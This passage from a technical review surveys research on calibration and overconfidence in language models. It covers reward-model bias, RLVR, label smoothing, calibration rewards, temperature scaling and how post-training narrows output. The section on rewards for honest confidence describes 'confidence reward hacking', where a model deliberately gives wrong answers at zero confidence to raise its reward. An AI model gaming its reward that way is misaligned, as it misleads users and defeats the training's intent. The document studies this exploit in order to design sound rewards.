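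### Reward models that favour confident wording

In RLHF, a reward model that favours confident wording would push the language model towards overconfidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found signs of this in an early OpenAssistant reward model, which scored plain statements at 4.03, strongly certain ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the bias more directly using RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3), and checked which version the reward model scored higher. The table shows results for two reward models, and for the second one again after the researchers retrained it to remove the bias.

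| How often the reward model preferred | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3 reward model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen response, with no confidence scores | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| High confidence over low, same chosen response | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence over low, same rejected response | 87% | 94% | 38% |
| A rejected response with high confidence over a chosen one with low | 59% | 52% | 31% |

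The bias was weaker in Tulu 2, a DPO model that can serve as a reward model. It gave the high-confidence version of a rejected response the higher score only 59% of the time.

It is less clear how much this bias harms calibration in ordinary training. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLHF. They then measured the models' stated confidence on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They say that PPO made calibration worse, but in their results ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13.

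Higher accuracy explains some of the falls in ECE. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost 1 both before and after PPO, which implies that the model stated nearly full confidence throughout.

The ordinary training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model rarely evaluated one. In another run, the researchers kept the biased reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. After this run, Llama's ECE was higher than before RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons, which is better evidence that the reward model can cause overconfidence.

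They tried two remedies. The first was the retrained reward model, which had learned to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The second keeps the original reward model but removes the confidence score from the response before scoring it. If $\hat r$ is the score of the remaining text, $\bar r$ a running average of recent scores, and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

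$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

A response with a stated confidence of 0.9 gains another 0.8 points if it scores one point above average and loses another 0.8 if it scores one point below.

| ECE of Llama 3 8B | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, direct answers | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
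| TruthfulQA, direct answers | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| GSM8K, step by step | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.155 |

Neither remedy needs an answer key, but both rely on human preferences or reward scores as a stand-in for correctness. They lowered the models' stated confidence but did little to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.589 before RLHF, 0.557 with the retrained reward model and 0.584 with the adjusted reward.

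A version of the method for DPO had a larger effect. Training a Mistral 7B DPO model further on the new preference pairs, without the confidence scores, lowered its ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.291 to 0.212. Training with an added term for the confidence scores lowered it to 0.104. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, training with this term raised AUROC from 0.525 in the original DPO model to 0.718.

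### Preference collapse

Preference training can also raise the probability a model gives an answer without any bias towards confident wording. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a model that reproduced this split would give A 70% of the probability that the two responses share. Preference training tends to give A more than that, much as maximising reward sharpened the model's probabilities in the theoretical example. Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

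They tested three DPO models and Vicuna-7B, which the paper classes as an RLHF model. They chose these four for their poor calibration, so the starting values aren't typical. To improve calibration, they gave the models further supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (school science), with only the correct letter as the target. In the table, the first ECE in each cell is for new questions from the same three sets, and the second is for ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in the training.

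| Model | After preference training | One fitted temperature | Label smoothing | Training on correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.190 / 0.101 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.122 / 0.082 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.101 / 0.050 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.187 / 0.112 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

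Accuracy rose slightly in all four models, and their responses did about as well as before in quality comparisons. But the remedy's success is only indirect evidence for the proposed cause, because supervised training on correct answer letters minimises log loss on the kind of question in the test and so should improve calibration whatever had damaged it. A direct test would vary the amount of collapse during preference training and measure ECE each time.

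Calibration and accuracy began to conflict when Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the text of the questions. The Tulu model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.090, even though the training penalized miscalibration. A model trained only to reduce ECE guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

### Supervised tuning and RLVR on the same tasks

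*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, compares SFT with RLVR on the same data. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or a content moderation set from OpenAI. They measured confidence by the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The results for Qwen3-8B are typical:

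| Accuracy and ECE | Starting model | SFT | RLVR | RLVR with a calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest moderation (not in training) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

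RLVR usually gave higher accuracy than SFT, but always a higher ECE. Its ECE was still lower than the starting model's in all twelve combinations of model and test, mainly because accuracy rose. In this experiment, RLVR left existing overconfidence in place rather than creating it.

To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers with reasoning from the starting models for each training question. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. RLVR can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence.

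The researchers then replaced the reasoning behind a decision with reasoning from another question that supported a different decision. The models switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token seems to match the conclusion of the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is sound. If seven of ten reasoning attempts lead to A and three to B, the semantic confidence in A is 0.7, but each attempt may end with a letter whose probability is 0.99.

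The SFT models answered without reasoning, so some of the difference in ECE may come from the reasoning rather than the training objective.

The calibration loss in the last column applies only to the decision token. When the decision is right, the target is a probability of 1 for that decision. When it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option. If a decision is right with probability $a$ and there are $K$ options, the average target for it is

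$$a+\frac{1-a}{K}$$

With two options and $a=0.8$, this equals 0.9. Even at its optimum, the loss therefore leaves the model somewhat overconfident, most of all on yes-or-no decisions. Giving the loss more weight lowered the ECE of Qwen3-1.7B on CommonsenseQA from 0.160 to 0.043, but raised it on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096.

### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Overconfidence from instruction tuning has a simpler remedy. In ordinary SFT, the target is a probability of 1 for the next token in the example, so a model that trains repeatedly on the same examples can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain. Label smoothing reserves a small share $\beta$ of the target and spreads it over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary:

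$$L=-(1-\beta)\ln p(y)-\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{v}\ln p(v)$$

Here $y$ is the token in the example. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a fully predictable token a probability of about 0.9.

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. The table shows the ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

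| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 data | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Smoothing helped much less in the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3. The researchers argue that a small network with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability as strongly, so it has less overconfidence to remove. They prove a lower bound on the entropy of a model's output that rises with vocabulary size and falls with network width.

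Gemma 2 2B is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, yet it benefited the most. The paper attributes this to Gemma 2's cap on its token scores, which supposedly lets the model become more overconfident. But by the paper's formula, smaller scores raise the minimum entropy, so the cap should limit overconfidence.

Smoothing reduces confidence everywhere, including where it was already accurate. If a token is right 60% of the time, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of about 0.54. Smoothing works when it offsets existing overconfidence, but it may correct too little or too much at a later stage of training. When Xiao and colleagues tried it on their preference-trained models, the ECE of Mistral-7B on the familiar question sets fell only from 0.201 to 0.187.

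### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from the usual reward for a right answer. If the answer has a chance $a$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected reward simplifies to

$$a^2-(q-a)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the model states the true chance. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average if the model states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The first term increases with $a$, so the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

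Other scoring rules can break this second property. Log loss also rewards honest confidence, but if it replaces the Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward is $a$ minus the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome. At $a=0.6$, this is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. The same holds whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

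The Brier penalty causes the same problem if its weight is too high. Doubling it gives an honest model $2a^2-a$ points, which is negative whenever $a$ is between 0 and 0.5. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that never makes a deliberate error worthwhile. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this exploit "confidence reward hacking" and reports that it can occur in practice.

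Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and everyday reasoning.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | ECE |
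|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and its AUROC is at chance, as would happen if it stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE there was still lower than the base model's because it answered more questions correctly. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its ECE rose. RLCR improved calibration and discrimination, though its accuracy on HotpotQA was about one percentage point lower than RLVR's.

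On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the RLVR model's final answers were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that decision tokens carry no information about confidence. That now seems too strong, because small differences among probabilities near 1 can still help rank answers.

RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on the other question sets was the lowest of the four but still large. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that Qwen3-8B, after RLCR on maths problems, was well calibrated on a maths competition test but still poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

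### One temperature for every prompt

Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities after training without changing which answer is most likely. A researcher chooses the temperature that minimises log loss on answers already marked right or wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that using the same temperature, 2.5, on several tests largely restored a preference-trained model's calibration. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

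The reward formula shows why one temperature can work so well. For example, a calibrated model might answer two groups of two-option questions, where the better answer is right 60% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. Reward training with $\beta=0.1$ raises the model's probabilities for these answers from 0.60 to 0.92 and from 0.90 to above 0.999. Dividing the scores by 6 brings them back to 0.60 and 0.85. The correction is imperfect because reward training adds to the gap between the two options' scores, while a temperature can only rescale it. It comes close here because training increased the gap by a similar factor in both groups.

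A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. Suppose a model is right on 70% of two-option history questions with confidence 0.9, and on 90% of two-option arithmetic questions with confidence 0.7. Matching confidence to accuracy requires a temperature of about 2.6 for history and 0.4 for arithmetic. With equal numbers of each, the single temperature that minimizes log loss is about 1.6, which gives confidences of 0.80 on history and 0.63 on arithmetic. The gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.10 on history but grows from 0.20 to 0.27 on arithmetic.

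*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports mild overconfidence in a 0.8-billion-parameter model from a family built for classification and similar decisions. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on general decisions but matched it on medical ones. Applying a single fitted temperature reduced the gap on general decisions to 1.4 points but made the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 points on financial ones.

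Fitting a temperature for each task may not be enough either. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrected stated confidence in 14 combinations of model and task. The average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one per task and 0.072 with one per combination. Such a correction requires answers marked right or wrong for every new use, and someone has to know what kind of prompt the model is getting.

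In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small component to predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests. But changing token probabilities doesn't necessarily change a model's wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models still used more phrases expressing certainty than doubt at the highest temperature setting.

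### Borrowing the base model's confidence

BaseCal, a method proposed by Tan and colleagues, estimates a post-trained model's confidence without labeled answers. The post-trained model writes a response, and its base model then reads the question and response. The confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the response's tokens.

Running a second model takes extra computation, so the researchers also trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities. The table shows ECE for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and includes a fitted temperature for comparison.

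| Question set | Own probabilities | Base model reads the response | Linear map | Temperature fitted to marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

BaseCal lowered ECE on every set, but ECE remained high on three of them. The base model may be overconfident in answers it didn't write, and averaging over tokens can hide doubt, as in the Sydney example.

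The fitted temperature did better on each set when it was fitted on marked answers from that set, but this advantage did not carry over to other sets. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on one of the four factual sets and tested it on another, ECE rose by 0.089 on average, while the linear map did about as well on unfamiliar sets as on familiar ones. They attribute the rise to differences in accuracy between the sets, since a temperature fitted where a model is often right will be too low where it is often wrong.

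BaseCal also needs the base model's weights, so it can't be used with most commercial models. Tan and colleagues tested it mainly on short factual answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* found agreement among answers more reliable for Qwen3 reasoning models.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Another approach is to train a model to predict the probability that it knows the answer, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(IK). When they trained a model on trivia, its P(IK) values still helped to separate the arithmetic, programming and passage-completion questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but were poorly calibrated.

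In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what such training teaches, using ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the right option. They then trained a LoRA adapter and a probe to predict that probability from the question and options, before the model answered. The test questions came from categories not used in training.

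Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04), while the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking the models for a number.

The researchers also compared the predictions with the concentration of each model's answers:

$$1-\frac{H}{\ln K}$$

$H$ is the entropy over the $K$ options, in nats. Concentration is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Concentration and accuracy can differ sharply. If a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, its concentration is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

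On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained prediction correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The prediction was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its correlation was 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic categories differed mainly in difficulty, while the medical test covered separate specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions also followed concentration more closely than accuracy. Across all the question sets, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the prediction was to concentration. Predictions began to follow concentration early in training. They began to follow accuracy later, and only on questions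 similar to the training questions.

Better calibration from this kind of training may therefore do little to help identify confident errors on unfamiliar topics. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one option for each of 100 training questions and gets 80 right. If it can't tell which 20 are wrong, its best confidence estimate is 0.8 for every question, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. On a new topic, the model may still predict 0.8 whenever it puts nearly all its probability on one option. If those answers are right only half the time, it will also be overconfident.

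The experiment tested only fairly small models on multiple-choice questions, which they answered without reasoning. A model trained with RLCR reasons about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, so it might find some of these errors. But reasoning about its own beliefs can't reveal an error that agrees with everything else the model has learned.

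## Prompt experiments: constrained and open-ended requests

Prompts differ in how much freedom they leave the model. A multiple-choice question allows only one of a few letters, a factual question allows one answer, worded in several ways, and a request for a story allows almost any text. The kind of request also determines what researchers can measure.

| Request | Example | What researchers can measure |
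|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Answer with A, B, C or D | Calibration |
| Short factual answer | Name the capital of Australia | Calibration, after deciding which wordings count as right |
| Writing under a rule | Describe animals without mentioning dogs | Obedience to the rule, and concentration |
| Free writing | Continue this story | Concentration |
| Random choice | Roll a fair die | Distance from the correct distribution |
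| Long factual answer | Write a biography | Calibration of each factual claim |

The marking rule affects measured accuracy even for short answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), requiring an exact match with a reference answer lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7% over 15 test settings. If confidence stays the same, measured overconfidence rises by 10.6 percentage points.

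### When the first token is not the answer

On a multiple-choice question, the probability of each letter can be a misleading measure of the model's confidence if the model is about to write something else. Suppose the next token is "The" with probability 0.90, A with 0.06, B with 0.02, and C and D with 0.01 each. Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to add up to one gives A a confidence of 0.60. But the model will nearly always start a sentence instead, and that sentence may end by choosing B.

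In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most likely answer letter differs from its written answer. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written response.

On MMLU, the model's first token and its written answer disagreed on 9% of questions for Mixtral, the lowest rate, and on 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model. That Llama 2 model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. Refusals caused some of the mismatches, but many had other causes.

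On the survey questions, a stricter instruction to start with a single letter reduced mismatches for five of the six models. Showing an example of the format often increased them. When the example ended in "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, though its written answers were spread more evenly.

The problem persisted in newer models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the most likely first token was an option letter. They checked again after starting the assistant's turn with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", a technique called prefilling. The table shows results on MMLU, with calibration error measured by a variant of ECE that adapts its bins to the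 data.

| Model | Letter comes first | With prefilling | Calibration error | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

This shows that part of a chat model's apparent miscalibration can come from reading its probabilities at the wrong point in its response, so a comparison with a base model could overstate the harm from post-training. It isn't an exact replication, because it doesn't compare first tokens with written answers question by question.

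The rescaled probabilities of the answer letters can still be informative when a model rarely starts its reply with a letter. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 63.1% when its answers were read from these probabilities, compared with 68.4% with prefilling. But the rescaled values can also be worthless. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, using a more complicated prompt. They quoted a multiple-choice question, including the instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

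For Qwen3-4B, the most likely next token was an answer letter on 118 of 120 prompts. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about $10^{-15}$. Rescaling their probabilities produced a normal-looking forecast, but its average AUROC over three Qwen3 models was 0.49, no better than chance. Prefilling the start of a reply about the readers raised the average AUROC to 0.62.

The same fault affects P(True) in lm-polygraph, a widely used software library that reads the probability of "True" where Qwen3 is about to write a letter or a label such as "(A)". On TriviaQA, the resulting AUROC was below chance. It rose to 0.868 when the labels were read after a suitable opening, and to 0.860 when "True" was rescaled against "False" in the original position. A poor P(True) result may therefore come from reading the wrong token rather than from a model's inability to check its answers.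 Guo, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted options before rescaling. A low total is a warning sign, but the rescaled values may still rank answers well, as they did on TriviaQA.

### Options compared with free answers

Giving a model a list of options changes both its accuracy and how researchers read its confidence. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same factual questions with and without options, and had them state their confidence each time. Each list contained the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, which is built from questions people asked to find information.

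| Model and question set | Accuracy, free answer | ECE, free answer | Accuracy, options | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56.2% | 0.315 | 81.4% | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 0.071 | 95.6% | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQA | 5.6% | 0.799 | 44.6% | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaVIQ | 36.3% | 0.532 | 60.1% | 0.267 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 75.5% | 0.153 | 81.4% | 0.101 |

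The experiment was inspired by a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But most of the improvement here seems to come from the options making the questions easier, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, accuracy and ECE sum to about 0.80 without options and 0.77 with them, so its average confidence probably hardly changed.

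ECE rose on TriviaQA for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo when the models were given answer options. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence, but that can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. At an accuracy of 95.6%, overconfidence alone could give GPT-4o an ECE of at most 0.044. Its ECE was higher, so the model must have been underconfident on many questions.

Answer options can also introduce errors. On TriviaQA, they led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer on 119 questions it had missed without them, but to a wrong answer on 57 it had answered correctly. Calibration problems were especially persistent for questions about people.

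### How much reasoning a question needs

A model's uncertainty about its next token is less useful when the answer takes several steps to work out. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Four models answered with just an option number, and the researchers measured how well the entropy of the models' predictions for that number separated right answers from wrong ones. Another language model estimated how many reasoning steps each question needed.

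| AUROC of entropy | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Maths | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In all four models, entropy did worse on questions that needed many steps, though the differences were modest. The need for reasoning doesn't explain every difference between subjects. For Qwen 72B, entropy was less informative about history than about maths.

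These values measure discrimination. The researchers also plotted calibration curves, which showed overconfidence at the lowest entropies in all four models. But the curves used rescaled entropy as confidence, and rescaled entropy is not a probability of being right.

Difficulty affects stated confidence too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. On a question set with four levels of difficulty, their overconfidence increased as the questions got harder.

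### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering, tend to state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with chat models of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. Every model received the same instructions to reason about the question, assess its confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

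The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.042 for a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. Accuracy was almost the same, at 71.8% and 72.7%, so higher accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE.

The main results for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, a separate reasoning model, on every question set. This suggests a copying mistake and makes that part of the evidence doubtful, but the other pairs show the same pattern.

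Yoon and colleagues removed pieces of the R1-trained model's reasoning and asked it to answer again, to find out which part of the reasoning mattered. They used TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of factual questions chosen to have one clear meaning.

| Reasoning kept | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
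| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Answering without reasoning first more than tripled ECE on TriviaQA, while accuracy fell by only three percentage points. Considering alternatives mattered most for calibration, and reasoning that led straight to the answer gave about the same ECE as no reasoning. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved how well its confidence ranked answers, because it mostly stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and its answers at 95% were usually right.

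Ordinary chat models could benefit from the same kind of reasoning. Adding three examples of it to the prompt lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5. Forcing a reasoning model to continue for longer didn't reliably help. The reasoning models rarely gave a confidence below 55%, so they were poorly calibrated on NonambigQA, where only about half their answers were correct.

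The three exceptions among the 36 comparisons were all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. When a chat model worked out an answer that wasn't among the options, it chose the closest one and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, since the options reveal that its original answer is wrong. A user would still benefit from this warning, but wouldn't get it on a free-form question.

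These results apply only to stated confidence. After step-by-step reasoning, semantic confidence was too low in Nakkiran and colleagues' base models, and the probability of the decision token was nearly always close to 1 in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments.

### How post-training narrows open-ended writing

To measure how concentrated a model's writing is, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

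$$B=\exp\Big(\frac{H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)}{N}\Big)$$

$H$ is the entropy, in nats, of the model's possible responses $Y$ to prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy per token. If a model chose evenly among four tokens at every step, its branching factor would be 4. If it chose among three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every step, its branching factor would be about 2.2.

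The researchers sampled 50 responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short responses, they calculated the entropy at each step. For long ones, they used the average negative log probability of the generated tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the response gets longer. Fifty samples miss some rare continuations, so the absolute values are probably too low. Ratios between a base model and its post-trained version are more reliable.

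The study compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on several tasks, varying how much detail the prompt gave. Post-training had the largest effect on the branching factor in every task. The table shows what had the next largest effect.

| Task | Detail added to the prompt | Next largest influences |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Solved examples | Prompt detail and model size |
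| Writing on a topic without using banned words (Cognac) | Banned words | Llama 2 or Llama 3 |
| News writing (BBC articles) | More of the article | Prompt detail and model size |
| Story writing | More of the plot | Llama 2 or Llama 3 |

The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times that of the post-trained models. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where in some cases the branching factor was about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 250,000 equally likely openings, and a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to between two and three.

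More detail in the prompt usually narrowed the output for news, but adding banned words in Cognac could raise the branching factor, perhaps because the model had to avoid its most likely continuations.

#### Why the output narrows further as the model writes

In most cases the branching factor also fell steadily over the course of the response, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so the decline doesn't require a meaningful topic.

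To test whether this came from the model's own earlier text, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, in both base and post-trained models. The models' next steps also became less predictable when a prompt about a warehouse robot gave unexpected news (a cart blocking its route) instead of reporting normal progress, though the effect was small in the most heavily post-trained models. Post-training narrows the output from the start, and the text already written narrows it further.

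Another experiment tested whether a few assistant-style words are enough to narrow a base model's output. Llama 3 70B, a base model, wrote most of each response. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came near the start of the response. The branching factor fell quickly on general requests and more slowly on MMLU.

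Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce text with few likely continuations, and that post-training mainly steers it toward such text with openings such as "Sure". The experiment only partly supports this. The small model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, so some of the drop in uncertainty may come from replacing those uncertain steps rather than from the effect of the supplied words on later text.

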